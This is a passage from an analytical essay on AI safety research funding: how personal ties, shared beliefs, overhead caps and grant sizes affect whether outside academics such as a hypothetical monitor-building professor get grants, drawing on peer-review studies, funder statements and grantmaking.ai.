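How often this happens depends on how much the estimates vary. Signals have variance 1 + *v* across all applicants, so the estimates have variance 1 / (1 + *v*). Their standard deviation is 0.89 for known applicants and 0.71 for strangers, so a bar of 1.0 is 1.12 standard deviations above the mean for known applicants and 1.41 for strangers.

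| | Known applicant | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 1 |
| Estimate after a signal of 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Signal needed to reach a bar of 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Share of the group passing a bar of 1.0 | 13% | 8% |
| Chance of passing it with a true quality of 1.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Share of the group passing a bar of −1.0 | 87% | 92% |

About 13% of known applicants pass, compared with about 8% of strangers, although the two groups are equally good. This mostly hurts the best strangers. An applicant whose true quality is 1.5, well above the bar, has a 69% chance of passing if known and a 31% chance if not. A mediocre applicant, with a quality of 0.5, has about a 7% chance either way.

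The effect reverses when the bar is below average quality. With a bar of −1.0, the funder accepts anyone who isn't clearly bad. Its estimates for strangers stay close to the average, which is above the bar, so it tends to accept them, but it knows enough about some acquaintances to reject them. A company that gives small computing credits to nearly everyone who asks might work like this. Grants for research teams rarely do, because funders usually reject most applicants.

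The model leaves out a good deal. Friends may exaggerate, so the known applicant's signal may be biased as well as clearer. A funder may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that strangers' proposals are worse on average or that strangers care less about its problem, and either belief would lower its estimates further. In the model, good intentions don't remove the gap, but more information about strangers' proposals narrows it. If a second reader assesses each stranger's proposal independently, with the same noise as the first, combining the two readings reduces the noise variance to 0.5 and raises the share of strangers who pass from 8% to 11%. Hallam can supply some of this information herself with working code, a pilot result, or a referee whose judgement the funder already trusts. A half-hour call may help as much, if a grantmaker has time for one.

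Comparing how funded projects turn out can mislead a funder that is checking for unfairness. In the model, the average true quality of applicants who pass the bar of 1.0 is about 1.45 for those the funder knows and 1.32 for strangers. A funder looking back at its grants would find that its acquaintances did slightly better and might conclude that it should rely on them more. But the two groups were equal before selection, and the difference arose because the funder knew so little about the strangers.

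### Evidence from science funding

No one has published a study of personal ties in AI safety grantmaking, but economists and scientists have studied them in government science agencies. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examined around 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. Because applicants with related reviewers might work in better areas, she compared applicants who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent committee members among them. Permanent members have more influence on a committee than temporary ones. She measured the quality of both funded and rejected proposals by citations to papers that the applicants published on the same topic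 around the time they applied.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 2% at a given level of quality, which is a modest bias. Li also found that committees were better at telling good proposals from bad ones when the work was close to their members' own, as the model would predict. The gain from expertise slightly outweighed the loss from bias, so replacing these reviewers with more distant ones might have made decisions worse.

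*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), an older Swedish study, found a larger effect. It compared the scientific competence scores of 114 applicants for the Swedish Medical Research Council's postdoctoral fellowships in 1995 with their publication records. The scores were confidential, and Wennerås and Wold obtained them after going to court. Women needed to be about two and a half times as productive as men to get the same score. Applicants affiliated with a committee member, for example through a supervisor, received about 0.22 extra points on a scale from 0 to 4, worth roughly three additional papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The council's rules barred the affiliated member from scoring these applicants, so the higher scores came from the other committee members.

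One round with 114 applicants is a small sample, and the affiliated applicants may have had strengths that a publication count misses. But Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on later Swedish applications in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008) and found a bonus of about 15% for applicants with a reviewer affiliation. Women, who had been at a disadvantage in the earlier round, now scored about 10% higher than men.

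Li's central finding probably applies to AI safety grants too, because a grantmaker who knows a line of research should be able to judge it better. But the balance she found between expertise and bias may be different there. Her reviewers knew the applicants' papers, whereas in a community as small as AI safety, people who know an applicant's papers have often also shared an office or a group of friends with the applicant. An NIH committee has many members, whose individual leanings partly cancel out, while one investigator at a community funder may decide whether a proposal goes any further. Citations, though imperfect, gave Li a measure of success that most medical researchers would accept. AI safety has no agreed measure of whether a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe, so a funder can't easily discover that its trusted advisers are wrong.

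The Swedish result suggests that conflict-of-interest rules may not prevent favoritism. When a recommender steps aside from a friend's application, the colleagues who decide may know about the friendship and want to stay on good terms with the recommender. Wennerås and Wold could show this effect only because a court gave them access to the files. Private foundations have no similar duty to disclose their scores.

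### The complaint about insider networks, and grantmaking.ai

In April 2026 a small team announced a public database of projects looking for money. In the announcement, *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) complained that most funding opportunities in AI safety were "behind insider networks", scattered across private emails and Slack channels, and that experienced grantmakers shared their real opinions of projects only in private conversations. He wrote that large funders were well suited to big grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks, but missed many smaller projects. Brooks was mainly concerned with new donors, who can't find good projects without knowing the right people. This also hurts outside researchers, because donors can't find them.

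Funders accept part of this criticism, and Coefficient would like to run more open calls once it has the staff. Bergal defended asking trusted advisers, saying they had knowledge she lacked. When the LTFF was looking for a new chair in 2023, Zhang listed a professional network near the bottom of the useful qualities, as something a newcomer could build later. A participant in the discussion of grantmaking.ai's first grant round said that money was available and that there were "not enough great applicants".

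That last reply is hard to reconcile with Hazell's account of promising proposals waiting in a queue, although both could be true in different places. A funder can have too few applications that it recognises as great and also too few staff to find out which of the others are great.

Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety donors, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, so its doubts about an applicant it doesn't know could reach several donors at once. An applicant who approaches several of these donors may therefore not get independent opinions.

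Any organisation, researcher or project can have a public profile on grantmaking.ai with its plans, funding needs and endorsements. Reviewers publish their favourites and their reasons, and anyone can comment. Brooks acknowledged that this might become a popularity contest, that low-quality reviews could steer money to harmful projects, and that public criticism could hurt applicants. He thought the team could manage these risks.

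The team tested the idea with a $1 million round for projects needing $5,000 to $50,000. The round opened on 29 June with money from the donor Anton Makiievskyi (Brooks, 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*). Applicants did not need an organisation's backing, and most of each application was public. The three reviewers were Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research firm Arb, and Marcus Abramovitch, a professional trader and donor. Kidd and Leech had already been Manifund regrantors, so the round made more of the process public but did not bring many new people into it. To involve more people in grant decisions, the team set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away.

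Manifund, which handled the payments, had paid 18 grants worth $557,800 by 5 August, and offers for another eight, worth $239,650, were pending. The 26 averaged just under $31,000, and $202,550 of the original $1 million had not yet been assigned. The first grants went out less than three weeks after the round opened. They included $50,000 for a postdoc on ways to verify how companies train advanced AI, $33,000 for an econometrician moving into work on AI, and $25,000 for a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. In public comments, seven of the 26 grants are credited to a particular reviewer, six of them to Leech alone. His stated interests, which included "weird maybe-cool ideas", may help unusual applicants but are still one person's taste.

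The list of winners does not show how many were outsiders. One commenter worried that the first few comments or recognisable names would sway reviewers, and suggested collecting reviewers' views privately before any discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. Endorsements could cause a similar problem. Hallam could put up a profile in an afternoon, but if nobody on the platform knows her work, it may get no comments while other profiles have ten.

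The public applications are useful for studying access because they include rejected proposals, which grant lists leave out. A researcher could remove the names from all the proposals, ask independent experts to score them, and check whether applicants with ties to the community did better than their scores would predict. A single round might be too small to give a clear answer, but Brooks hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first one went well.

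Lightcone Commons, a shared platform for applying to several funders, gives its evaluators more freedom. Its *The commons without the tragedy* says that they can recommend any organisation in the world, including ones that never applied, and that the platform also takes in applications from Manifund, the LTFF and grantmaking.ai. The evaluators come from the organisers' and funders' networks, and they earn 2% of the money donors entrust to them. That is $1,000 on a $50,000 grant and $16,000 on an $800,000 grant. An evaluator who needs two days to check a stranger's small project will earn more by spending that time on a large organisation whose work they already know.

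## Why funders prefer applicants who share their concerns

A grantmaker who is sure that Ruth Hallam can build good monitors may still worry that she will drift back to studying accidental failures, the subject of most papers in her field. So funders are interested in what applicants care about as well as what they can do.

That interest could lead a funder to favour members of the EA community, anyone who accepts the community's threat model, or any project that addresses that threat model, whatever the applicant believes. Only a preference for community members would disadvantage Hallam, who shares the community's concerns but knows nobody in it.

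### What funders have said

Open Philanthropy made the clearest statement about a grantee's outlook in 2016, when it explained its $5.6 million grant for Stuart Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. Russell had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy considered him "more focused on reducing potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", particularly the risks it cared about most, than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It also mentioned his good reputation and skill as a communicator.

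In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy openly gave Russell's concern as a reason but did not mention ties to effective altruism. It also wanted the grant to help found an academic field, and the director of a new centre influences its topics and students for years. A funder has more reason to care about that person's views than about those of someone testing monitors for two years.

The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) explained in a public question-and-answer session that December why it had turned down several professors, one of them with tens of thousands of citations. The fund aimed to improve the long-term course of civilisation, mainly by reducing catastrophic risks, and to promote longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in today's decisions. It rejected the professors largely because their plans seemed designed for some other goal. Their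 applications were often excellent, but one of the fund's representatives wrote that it would be a "suspicious convergence" if work designed for another goal also turned out to be excellent for the long-term future. When applicants didn't argue that their work was, the representative looked for an argument and usually found none.

This judgement was about projects, so a professor could in principle have answered it with a stronger proposal. Another answer was more encouraging to outsiders. The latest round had brought many applications from people with little involvement in the longtermist community. None had met the bar for funding, but some were novel and good enough that the manager was keen to fund similar applicants. Asya Bergal told a physicist that she did not expect newcomers to have a record in AI safety. She considered how impressive their work was by the standards of their own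 field, their references, and especially whether the proposal showed an understanding of the topic.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), run by people from the same team, has similar criteria. According to its undated page *Our grantmaking process*, its grantmakers look for a clear theory of change and a record of valuable work, but they are "very open" to applicants with no experience in AI safety who show promise in other ways. The grantmakers disagree among themselves about how and when AI might become dangerous. They are particularly wary of projects that could speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe.

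None of these funders lists membership of the EA community as a criterion, and neither did Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call. In late 2024, an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote that the organization had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including the premise that AI poses such a risk at all. They linked to one example and did not say how many of these people worked on AI. Still, if the claim is even roughly right, staff have not made sharing their beliefs a condition of funding.

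In some statements, funders do single people out by their beliefs. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, said in the 2020 session that he wanted to pay to free more academics from teaching, and that he thought many "longtermist academics" could get such a grant but had not considered it. He was describing academics who already shared the fund's view, whether or not they belonged to its network.

### Why a grantee's motives can matter

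Suppose Hallam wins a two-year grant, and after eight months a new AI model defeats all her monitors in ways she cannot explain. Her plan no longer makes sense. She could spend a year designing harder tests of concealment and perhaps publish one paper, or she could adapt her monitors to catch ordinary errors in commercial software and publish three. Her students need publications, and her department counts them. The grant agreement does not cover this choice because nobody foresaw it. A researcher who badly wants to know whether people can control a deceptive AI will probably choose the harder tests without prompting.

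A funder could monitor a grantee more closely, but that takes time. The Long-Term Future Fund required grantees to report how they had spent their money, and it examined their work in detail only if they applied for a renewal. Many of its grants were too small to justify closer review. Some people at the fund were interested in recording predictions about each grant and checking them later, but one manager who had tried this elsewhere estimated that writing a useful set took at least 5–10 hours.

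Some think-tanks and academic centres seek influence first and promise to use it well later. A donor knows much less than the applicant about what will happen then, and Adam Gleave, a fund manager who later founded FAR.AI, found it "hard to know if they'll follow through". Other managers distrusted academic incentives so much that they preferred to fund researchers working alone. Gleave was less keen on that because he thought it hard for people to do great work without an organisation.

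Motives matter even more if the funder hopes the grant will lead to a career in AI safety. Bergal wrote that if a smart person tried AI safety and turned out to be good at it, the fund had in a sense paid for a lifetime of research. The fund gets much less if the person returns to their old subject when the money runs out. Researchers tend to follow their own interests, so changing what they work on can be surprisingly hard, according to another answer in the session.

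A rough calculation shows when motives should outweigh skill. Let *m* be the share of a project that the funder can check, *c* the share of the remaining effort that the grantee devotes to the funder's problem, and *k* the grantee's skill. The value of the grant to the funder is then

*V* = *k* [*m* + (1 − *m*)*c*].

In this example, a committed researcher has *c* = 0.8 and an indifferent one has *c* = 0.4. The numbers are invented, but the contrast between the two kinds of project does not depend much on them.

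| | Project that is easy to check | Open-ended project |
|---|---|---|
| Share the funder can check (*m*) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Value from the committed researcher, *k* = 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Value from the indifferent researcher, *k* = 1 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Extra skill the indifferent researcher needs to match it | 4% | 48% |

The funder should choose the indifferent researcher for the checkable project if that researcher is even slightly better at the work, but for the open-ended project only if they are about 50% better. The formula assigns misdirected effort a value of zero. If some of that effort makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, its value is negative, and commitment matters more.

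The formula also assumes that the funder can observe *c*. Any applicant can learn to write a paragraph about losing control of AI, so a grantmaker who wants better evidence of concern will look for earlier work on the problem, time at a safety organisation, or an easy familiarity with the arguments. All of these are more common inside the community, which is how a preference for concern can turn into a preference for insiders. Hallam, who reached her views through her own research, may therefore seem less committed than someone who has read the forums for years and mainly wants a job.

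Funders can also keep a project on course by paying in stages or by making a second grant depend on what the first one achieved. This gives even a researcher indifferent to their concerns a reason to deliver. But the prospect of a second grant works only if the researcher thinks it is likely, so it is a weaker incentive when a call may never reopen or the fund may close.

### The dispute over benchmarks for AI agents

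In 2024 an EA Forum user complained that money meant for reducing risk was helping people make AI more capable. The user questioned two grants that Open Philanthropy had made after a call for benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI agents can do. Karthik Narasimhan at Princeton received about $1 million for a benchmark in software engineering. Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon received about half as much for one based on web tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Both professors also built agents. Narasimhan had written on LinkedIn that his goal was to build intelligent agents, and Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, which was developing an open-source agent that writes software.

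Open Philanthropy had anticipated this. In a webinar about the call, Max Nadeau said that researchers would have to put some effort into building a capable agent, because otherwise the benchmark would understate what existing models could do. He expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

One commenter thought suspicion could be justified, because a grant might subsidise the recipient's harmful work and a researcher who chooses harmful projects may have poor taste in helpful ones. But these worries are stronger when the funder cannot tell whether it got the work it paid for, and the commenter thought benchmarks were unusually easy to judge. Other researchers can run the tests and check whether the tasks are realistic and the scoring is sound.

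That is a good answer to the worry about drift but a weaker one to the worry about subsidy, because funders can't tell from an excellent benchmark what else the laboratory did. If the grant pays a student whom Neubig would otherwise have paid from another source, he can spend the money from that source on agents. But the commenter pointed out that work on a benchmark may also take some of a researcher's attention away from harmful projects. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which effect was larger.

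A benchmark can also speed up AI directly by giving developers a target, and this effect doesn't depend on the professors' motives. The commenter expected a new benchmark mostly to replace other targets of similar quality, while giving the public a better idea of how fast AI was improving. The commenter remained mildly sceptical of the grants because many projects of this sort turn out to be underwhelming.

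Another commenter judged the grants by how many people they would attract to AI safety. The commenter thought about $1.5 million was probably too much if only one additional person was working in the field a year later, and almost certainly well spent if there were ten. By that standard, a professor from outside the community has an advantage over an insider, because the field has not yet reached the professor's students and colleagues.

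The two grants show that Open Philanthropy would pay academics whose main ambitions lay elsewhere if it wanted a specific product from them. Hallam might do well to propose something equally specific, such as a public set of sabotage tasks with a scoring method, and leave the open-ended questions for a second grant.

### Whether academics should try other funders first

A professor with a relevant project and the right motives may still face the objection that she could get the money elsewhere. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that academics working on alignment should consider applying to conventional funders first, because independent researchers have fewer places to go. If the National Science Foundation pays for Hallam's postdoc, a community funder can support a researcher without a university position. The commenter made exceptions for research that conventional funders would not support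 and for expenses that would make researchers more productive but that those funders would not cover. The commenter also proposed that someone help alignment academics win conventional grants.

In 2020, some of the LTFF's managers valued research that other funders were likely to overlook, and one of them preferred small grants to individuals partly because larger donors rarely made them.

The argument depends on conventional funders being willing to pay. In the United States, federal agencies have "a limited appetite for alignment research", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer is an AI publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. The article gives no figures, but Russell's finances in 2016 are some evidence for the claim. He had about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme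 Trust, a British charity that supports academic research. A further $340,000 came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. He estimated that his centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year, and most of the existing money already had a use.

Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because it was months away and the competition was strong. It knew of no other funder likely to give the centre substantial support soon. So even a very prominent professor who could raise money from conventional funders for his research group could not, at that point, raise enough from them for a centre devoted to AI safety.

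More public money is available now, but demand for it is high. The British government's Alignment Project shortlisted only about one in eight applications in its first round. The topic also matters. Paul Denner could probably send his robustness theorem to a federal panel almost unchanged, while a study of planted goals in AI agents would need more explanation. Advising every academic to try public funders first would be reasonable for the theorem, but it could delay the study of planted goals by a year.

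The case for sending academics elsewhere also depends on whether a community funder is short of money or staff time. In December 2020 the LTFF had about $315,000 in hand, and one manager guessed that it could use $2 million over the next year without lowering its standards. A grant to a professor then left noticeably less for everyone else. In 2026, by Hazell's account, Coefficient is short of staff time. Turning away a professor who wants $800,000 might save no more of it than turning away an individual who wants $50,000. The case is therefore much better at the small Transformative AI Fund than at Coefficient.

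### What funders lose by backing people who agree with them

If every grantee accepts the same threat model, few have much reason to look for its flaws. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community maintains its shared outlook through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. In their opening illustration, a computer science student joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and keeps reading the safety research that community members post on those forums.

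The study describes a culture but does not test whether that culture's beliefs are false. Other fields also teach newcomers a common outlook, but most are corrected by results more often. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that some of the dangers these donors worry about may appear only in the future, so the donors get little useful feedback on their strategies. They link the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" partly to the influence of the rationalists, the community that formed around LessWrong.

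People in the AI safety field don't all share the same concerns. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers found more opposition to such views than they had expected. Interviewees also thought their own community had made mistakes, including being insular and relying too much on theoretical arguments. Seventeen people are too few to show how common each opinion is, but the interviews suggest that a funder can find dissent within the field.

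Gaps in expertise are harder to spot when grantmakers and applicants come from the same circle. According to Transformer, some researchers in natural language processing, the academic study of how computers handle human language, have voiced frustration with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its inner workings. They object that the newcomers pay little attention to mainstream academic venues and tend to reinvent existing methods. A grantmaker from the same circle as the newcomers might not notice the duplication and would fund the same work again. One person answering questions in the LTFF's 2020 session regretted that the longtermist community had so few people with a background in history, and thought it could do better at working with the social sciences.

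Concern can also distort research. Transformer quotes a group of researchers on studies of scheming, in which an AI system deceives people to pursue its own goals. They take the risk seriously but warn that researchers who worry about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as some did in studies of apes and language 50 years ago. A colleague of Hallam's who doubts the risk might design a stricter test, but she might also be too quick to dismiss a positive result. The best team could well include both of them.

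### Critics who depend on the funders they criticise

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released a paper arguing that research on existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. In a forum post, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer (2021) wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. According to the post, some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. They warned in private that criticising central figures in EA could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the warnings were justified.

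Several funders replied under the post. Nick Beckstead, a grantmaker, promised that such criticism would not be "a black mark" in any funding decision he made. Holden Karnofsky wrote that whoever had given the warnings did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and that he was glad to see the paper published. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and Vollmer of EA Funds both said they were interested in funding critical work.

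These were clear assurances from people with the power to keep them, and Cremer did not report that any funder had refused a grant because of the paper. But the pressure she described came from colleagues who were guessing what funders wanted. Even if every funder keeps its word, a junior researcher who believes those colleagues may decide not to publish. A community member wrote in *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* that fears of annoying an important funder were probably common, and was dismayed at how much they had shaped discussion. In the 2024 exchange about Open Philanthropy's dissenting grantees, one critic guessed that Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money, was less tolerant of public criticism than the staff who recommend the grants.

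Commenters on Cremer's post argued about what funders owe their critics. One found the paper poorly argued and thought that people who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. Another replied that it is hard to separate a judgement about quality from disagreement with the conclusions. A third thought it would help to have more funders who deferred to each other less, because repeated rejection would then be better evidence of weak work. AI safety has gained funders since 2021, but some of them take advice from Coefficient or money from Moskovitz.

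A tenured professor risks less than most researchers by publishing something a funder will dislike, because the university pays her salary whether or not the grant is renewed. Her postdocs and students do not have that protection. If she found that a popular safety method did not work, she could say so without losing her salary, but a postdoc whose contract depended on the next grant might prefer to leave their name off the paper.

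## Overhead limits and small grants in a university budget

If Coefficient Giving approves Ruth Hallam's project, her university must still agree to accept the grant, and it may lose money by doing so. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits overhead at universities and community colleges to 10% of total direct costs.

The 10% limit applies to direct costs, not to the whole grant. A $100 grant with $10 of overhead exceeds it, because $10 is about 11% of the remaining $90. A $110 grant can include $10 of overhead, because the other $100 is direct costs, so overhead can be at most one eleventh of an award, or about 9.1%.

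The main grantee on a joint project also may not charge overhead on money it passes to another institution. The earlier version of Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* did not contain this restriction. If Hallam had $300,000 of direct costs and $100,000 of that went to a partner elsewhere, her university could claim $20,000 in overhead, while the earlier version seems to have allowed $30,000.

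Several other funders have also capped overhead at 10%, including OpenAI for its 2023–24 safety grants and the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's former philanthropic fund. GiveWell (2023), which recommends global health charities, also allows 10%, but excludes any part of a subgrant above $25,000 from the base. Giving What We Can's *Policy on Indirect Costs* extends the limit to other organisations when the money is for a particular project. Among large science foundations, the Gates Foundation has also paid US universities up to 10%, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative up to 15% and the Simons Foundation 20%. Coefficient's cap is at the low end of this range, but most research offices will have seen one like it before.

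### What the same project would bring from a federal agency

American universities negotiate their own overhead rates with the federal government. Each rate has an administrative part and a facilities part. The government has capped the administrative part at 26% since the 1990s, while the facilities part varies by institution. Some universities have total rates above 60%, according to NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), a paper from the largest American teachers' union. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*, the policy of the university's arts, sciences and engineering faculties, gives a rate of 68.5% for research on campus and 26% for research elsewhere. Yale's research rate was 67.5% in early 2025.

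These percentages look worse next to Coefficient's 10% than they really are, because they apply to a smaller base. Modified total direct costs, as the government calls this base, leave out equipment, tuition and most of any large subgrant. If *D* is the direct cost of a project, *b* the share of it inside the base and *r* the negotiated rate, the overhead is *rbD*, and a fixed award of *A* pays for direct costs of

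*D* = *A* / (1 + *rb*).

Suppose Hallam's project has direct costs of $300,000 and her university has a negotiated overhead rate of 55%. The table's last column assumes that a third of her costs, $100,000 in the first case, are tuition and equipment.

| | 10% of all direct costs | 55% of all direct costs | 55%, a third of costs outside the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead on $300,000 of direct costs | $30,000 | $165,000 | $110,000 |
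| Shortfall if the funder pays only 10% | None | $135,000 | $80,000 |
| Direct costs that a $330,000 award covers | $300,000 | About $213,000 | About $241,000 |

The bottom row shows why a donor would want a cap. At the full rate, $330,000 from Coefficient would pay for $59,000–87,000 less of Hallam's research. But the cap increases total research only if the university covers the shortfall with money it would have spent on something less useful.

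### Who covers the shortfall

Universities mostly cover unpaid overhead themselves, from tuition, endowments or state funds. NEA ranks them as the second-largest funders of academic research. The University of California follows a principle of recovering its full costs and describes overhead payments as reimbursement for money it has already spent. Harvard FAS warns that unpaid overhead diverts funds from its other priorities.

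The true shortfall on a project like Hallam's is probably smaller than the table suggests. A negotiated rate is an average that includes the cost of chemistry and biology laboratories, while Hallam's group mainly needs desks and cloud accounts in a building that already exists. A university might reasonably accept $30,000 for the sake of the students she would train, or to keep a professor who could move elsewhere. This reasoning works less well for the fiftieth such grant than for the first, because the university eventually needs more space and staff. Universities without much spare money will reach that point sooner.

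University rules vary considerably. Pace University (2025), in New York, charges its full federal rate but makes an exception for nonprofit sponsors that have "a stated policy" of paying a different one. At a university with that rule, applicants to Coefficient don't have to argue for special treatment, because it publishes its cap. A donor with no written policy could be harder to accommodate. Under Pace University's *Indirect Cost Policy* (2023), a professor who wants a waiver has to discuss it with the provost, and the finance office should be told at least 10 days before the proposal goes out. The president must approve any waiver of $25,000 or more, which would include a shortfall of $80,000.

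Harvard has been stricter since November 2025, when it began a pilot that requires at least 15% overhead on everything in a foundation grant except capital equipment. On $300,000 with no equipment, that is $45,000, or $15,000 more than Coefficient allows. The professor can cover the difference from discretionary funds, or charge the grant for something the faculty would normally pay for, such as part of her own academic-year salary, office supplies or rent. If she charges $15,000 of salary to a $330,000 award, $285,000 is left for the research. Harvard grants waivers only in rare cases, and those above $50,000 need approval from the dean's office in arts and sciences.

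Harvard exempts some awards from the minimum, including early-career grants. To qualify, the funder's guidelines must say the grant is specifically for early-career researchers, and the professor must be untenured and within ten years of her PhD. A new assistant professor might qualify if a funder ran a separate call for start-up packages, but a general call that welcomes new faculty might not count. Hallam, who has tenure, would not qualify either way.

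An unfamiliar funder can also create extra paperwork. When a team at UC Berkeley was preparing a proposal for the FTX Future Fund, the university's research office needed the foundation's full name, address and charitable status in the Bahamas. Administrators at a centre with several Coefficient grants will usually have settled such questions years ago, but Hallam's grant may be the first her office has handled.

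The cap also affects the choice between universities and other institutions. Coefficient's policy sets no percentage limit for independent nonprofits, and the 2025 technical safety call offered existing nonprofits general support, which can pay for rent and administration as well as research. If Hallam's project had $300,000 in direct costs and needed $60,000 for office space and administration, a nonprofit could ask for all $360,000, while her university could ask for $330,000 and would have to find the other $30,000.

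### The attempts to cap federal overhead

The comparison with federal grants nearly changed in February 2025, when the NIH, which funds medical research, announced a flat overhead rate of 15% for universities. A federal court in Massachusetts permanently blocked the policy in April, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The appeals court held that the cap broke a provision Congress had put in every health budget since 2018 and that it conflicted with federal regulations on overhead rates, according to *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable.

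The administration chose not to appeal further. R&D World expected the decision to end similar efforts at the Departments of Energy and Defense. In August a judge ordered the government to pay the legal fees of a university association that had defeated the Pentagon's cap (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026, *US must pay university group’s legal fees*, Reuters).

Congress rejected a similar cap in 2017, a proposed 10% limit at the NIH, according to Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Appeals Court Preserves NIH Research Funding*. In the 2026 budget it kept the existing system of negotiated rates but told agencies to discuss alternatives, including one that research associations have designed (*FABBS's Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case*, 2026). These rates could still change, because the budget laws barred changes only until 30 September 2026 and the government can rewrite its own regulations.

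A federal cap of 15% could have removed the difference for Hallam. With $100,000 of her costs outside the base, overhead would be 15% of the remaining $200,000, or $30,000, the same amount Coefficient would pay. She might still have been worse off, because a university that loses federal overhead has less money to subsidise grants from foundations.

In Britain, universities work out the full economic cost of a project, which includes part of the professor's salary, buildings and central services. The research councils normally pay 80% of it. Suppose a project has a full cost of £500,000, of which £300,000 is direct spending by Coefficient's definition. A research council would pay £400,000 and Coefficient £330,000. An applicant can narrow the gap by budgeting for her own time as a direct cost. English universities get some public money to support research that charities fund. That money is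 meant for grants that UK charities award in open competition, so an American funder's grant is unlikely to qualify.

### How much staff time a grant buys

Many community grants have been too small for the overhead rate to matter much. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* lists 61 awards dated May to October 2023, besides a few larger and smaller ones that the fund described at length. The 61 range from $500 for a laptop to $115,000 for a master's degree at New York University, with a median of $19,200. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund paid out about $5.4 million in 141 grants over 11 months, an average of $38,000.

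In one award on the list, the fund gave a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford $66,046 for a year's tuition and living expenses. A student at an American university can easily cost as much. A new postdoc on the NIH's 2025 pay scale earns about $62,000, or roughly $80,000 with benefits. The table uses $66,000 a year for a student and $80,000 for a postdoc, and assumes that the university takes its 10% overhead first.

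| Award | Time of one PhD student | Time of one postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF median, $19,200 | 3 months | Under 3 months |
| LTFF average, $38,000 | 6 months | 5 months |
| Transformative AI Fund, $150,000 | 2 years | 1 year 8 months |
| Coefficient technical grant, about $800,000 | 11 years | 9 years |

Only seven of the 61 LTFF awards could have paid for a year at the Oxford price, and one of those was the Oxford award. Most of the others were stipends for a few months of study or research. A professor could have used $19,200 for computing or a summer student, but not to start a new line of research.

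The LTFF's successor will be more useful to professors if it makes grants near $150,000, the top of its normal range, which is enough to pay a postdoc for most of two years. The fund expects grants above $300,000 to be rare, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It also wants to back people starting something new, and an established professor's next project may not look new enough.

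The grants are also short. Even a two-year project under the 2025 call would cover less than half of a typical American PhD. Five years at the Oxford price would cost about $330,000 before overhead. If Hallam takes on a student with a two-year grant, she needs two renewals to cover all five years. Even with a 70% chance of each, she would get both only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

The student faces less risk if the department promises support through teaching assistantships. The student could then finish, but would spend less time on the research. Hallam could also avoid the problem by hiring a postdoc for two years, or by paying for the last two years of a student who already works on monitors. Both options require someone already trained, so a short grant does less to bring new people into AI safety, which is one reason funders give for supporting universities.

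Independent researchers can manage with short grants more easily than professors can. The LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and during that time he and his team published work on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside language models. Smith could decide for himself whether to risk the next six months, but a professor who admits a student takes a similar risk on the student's behalf.

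### Ways round the limits

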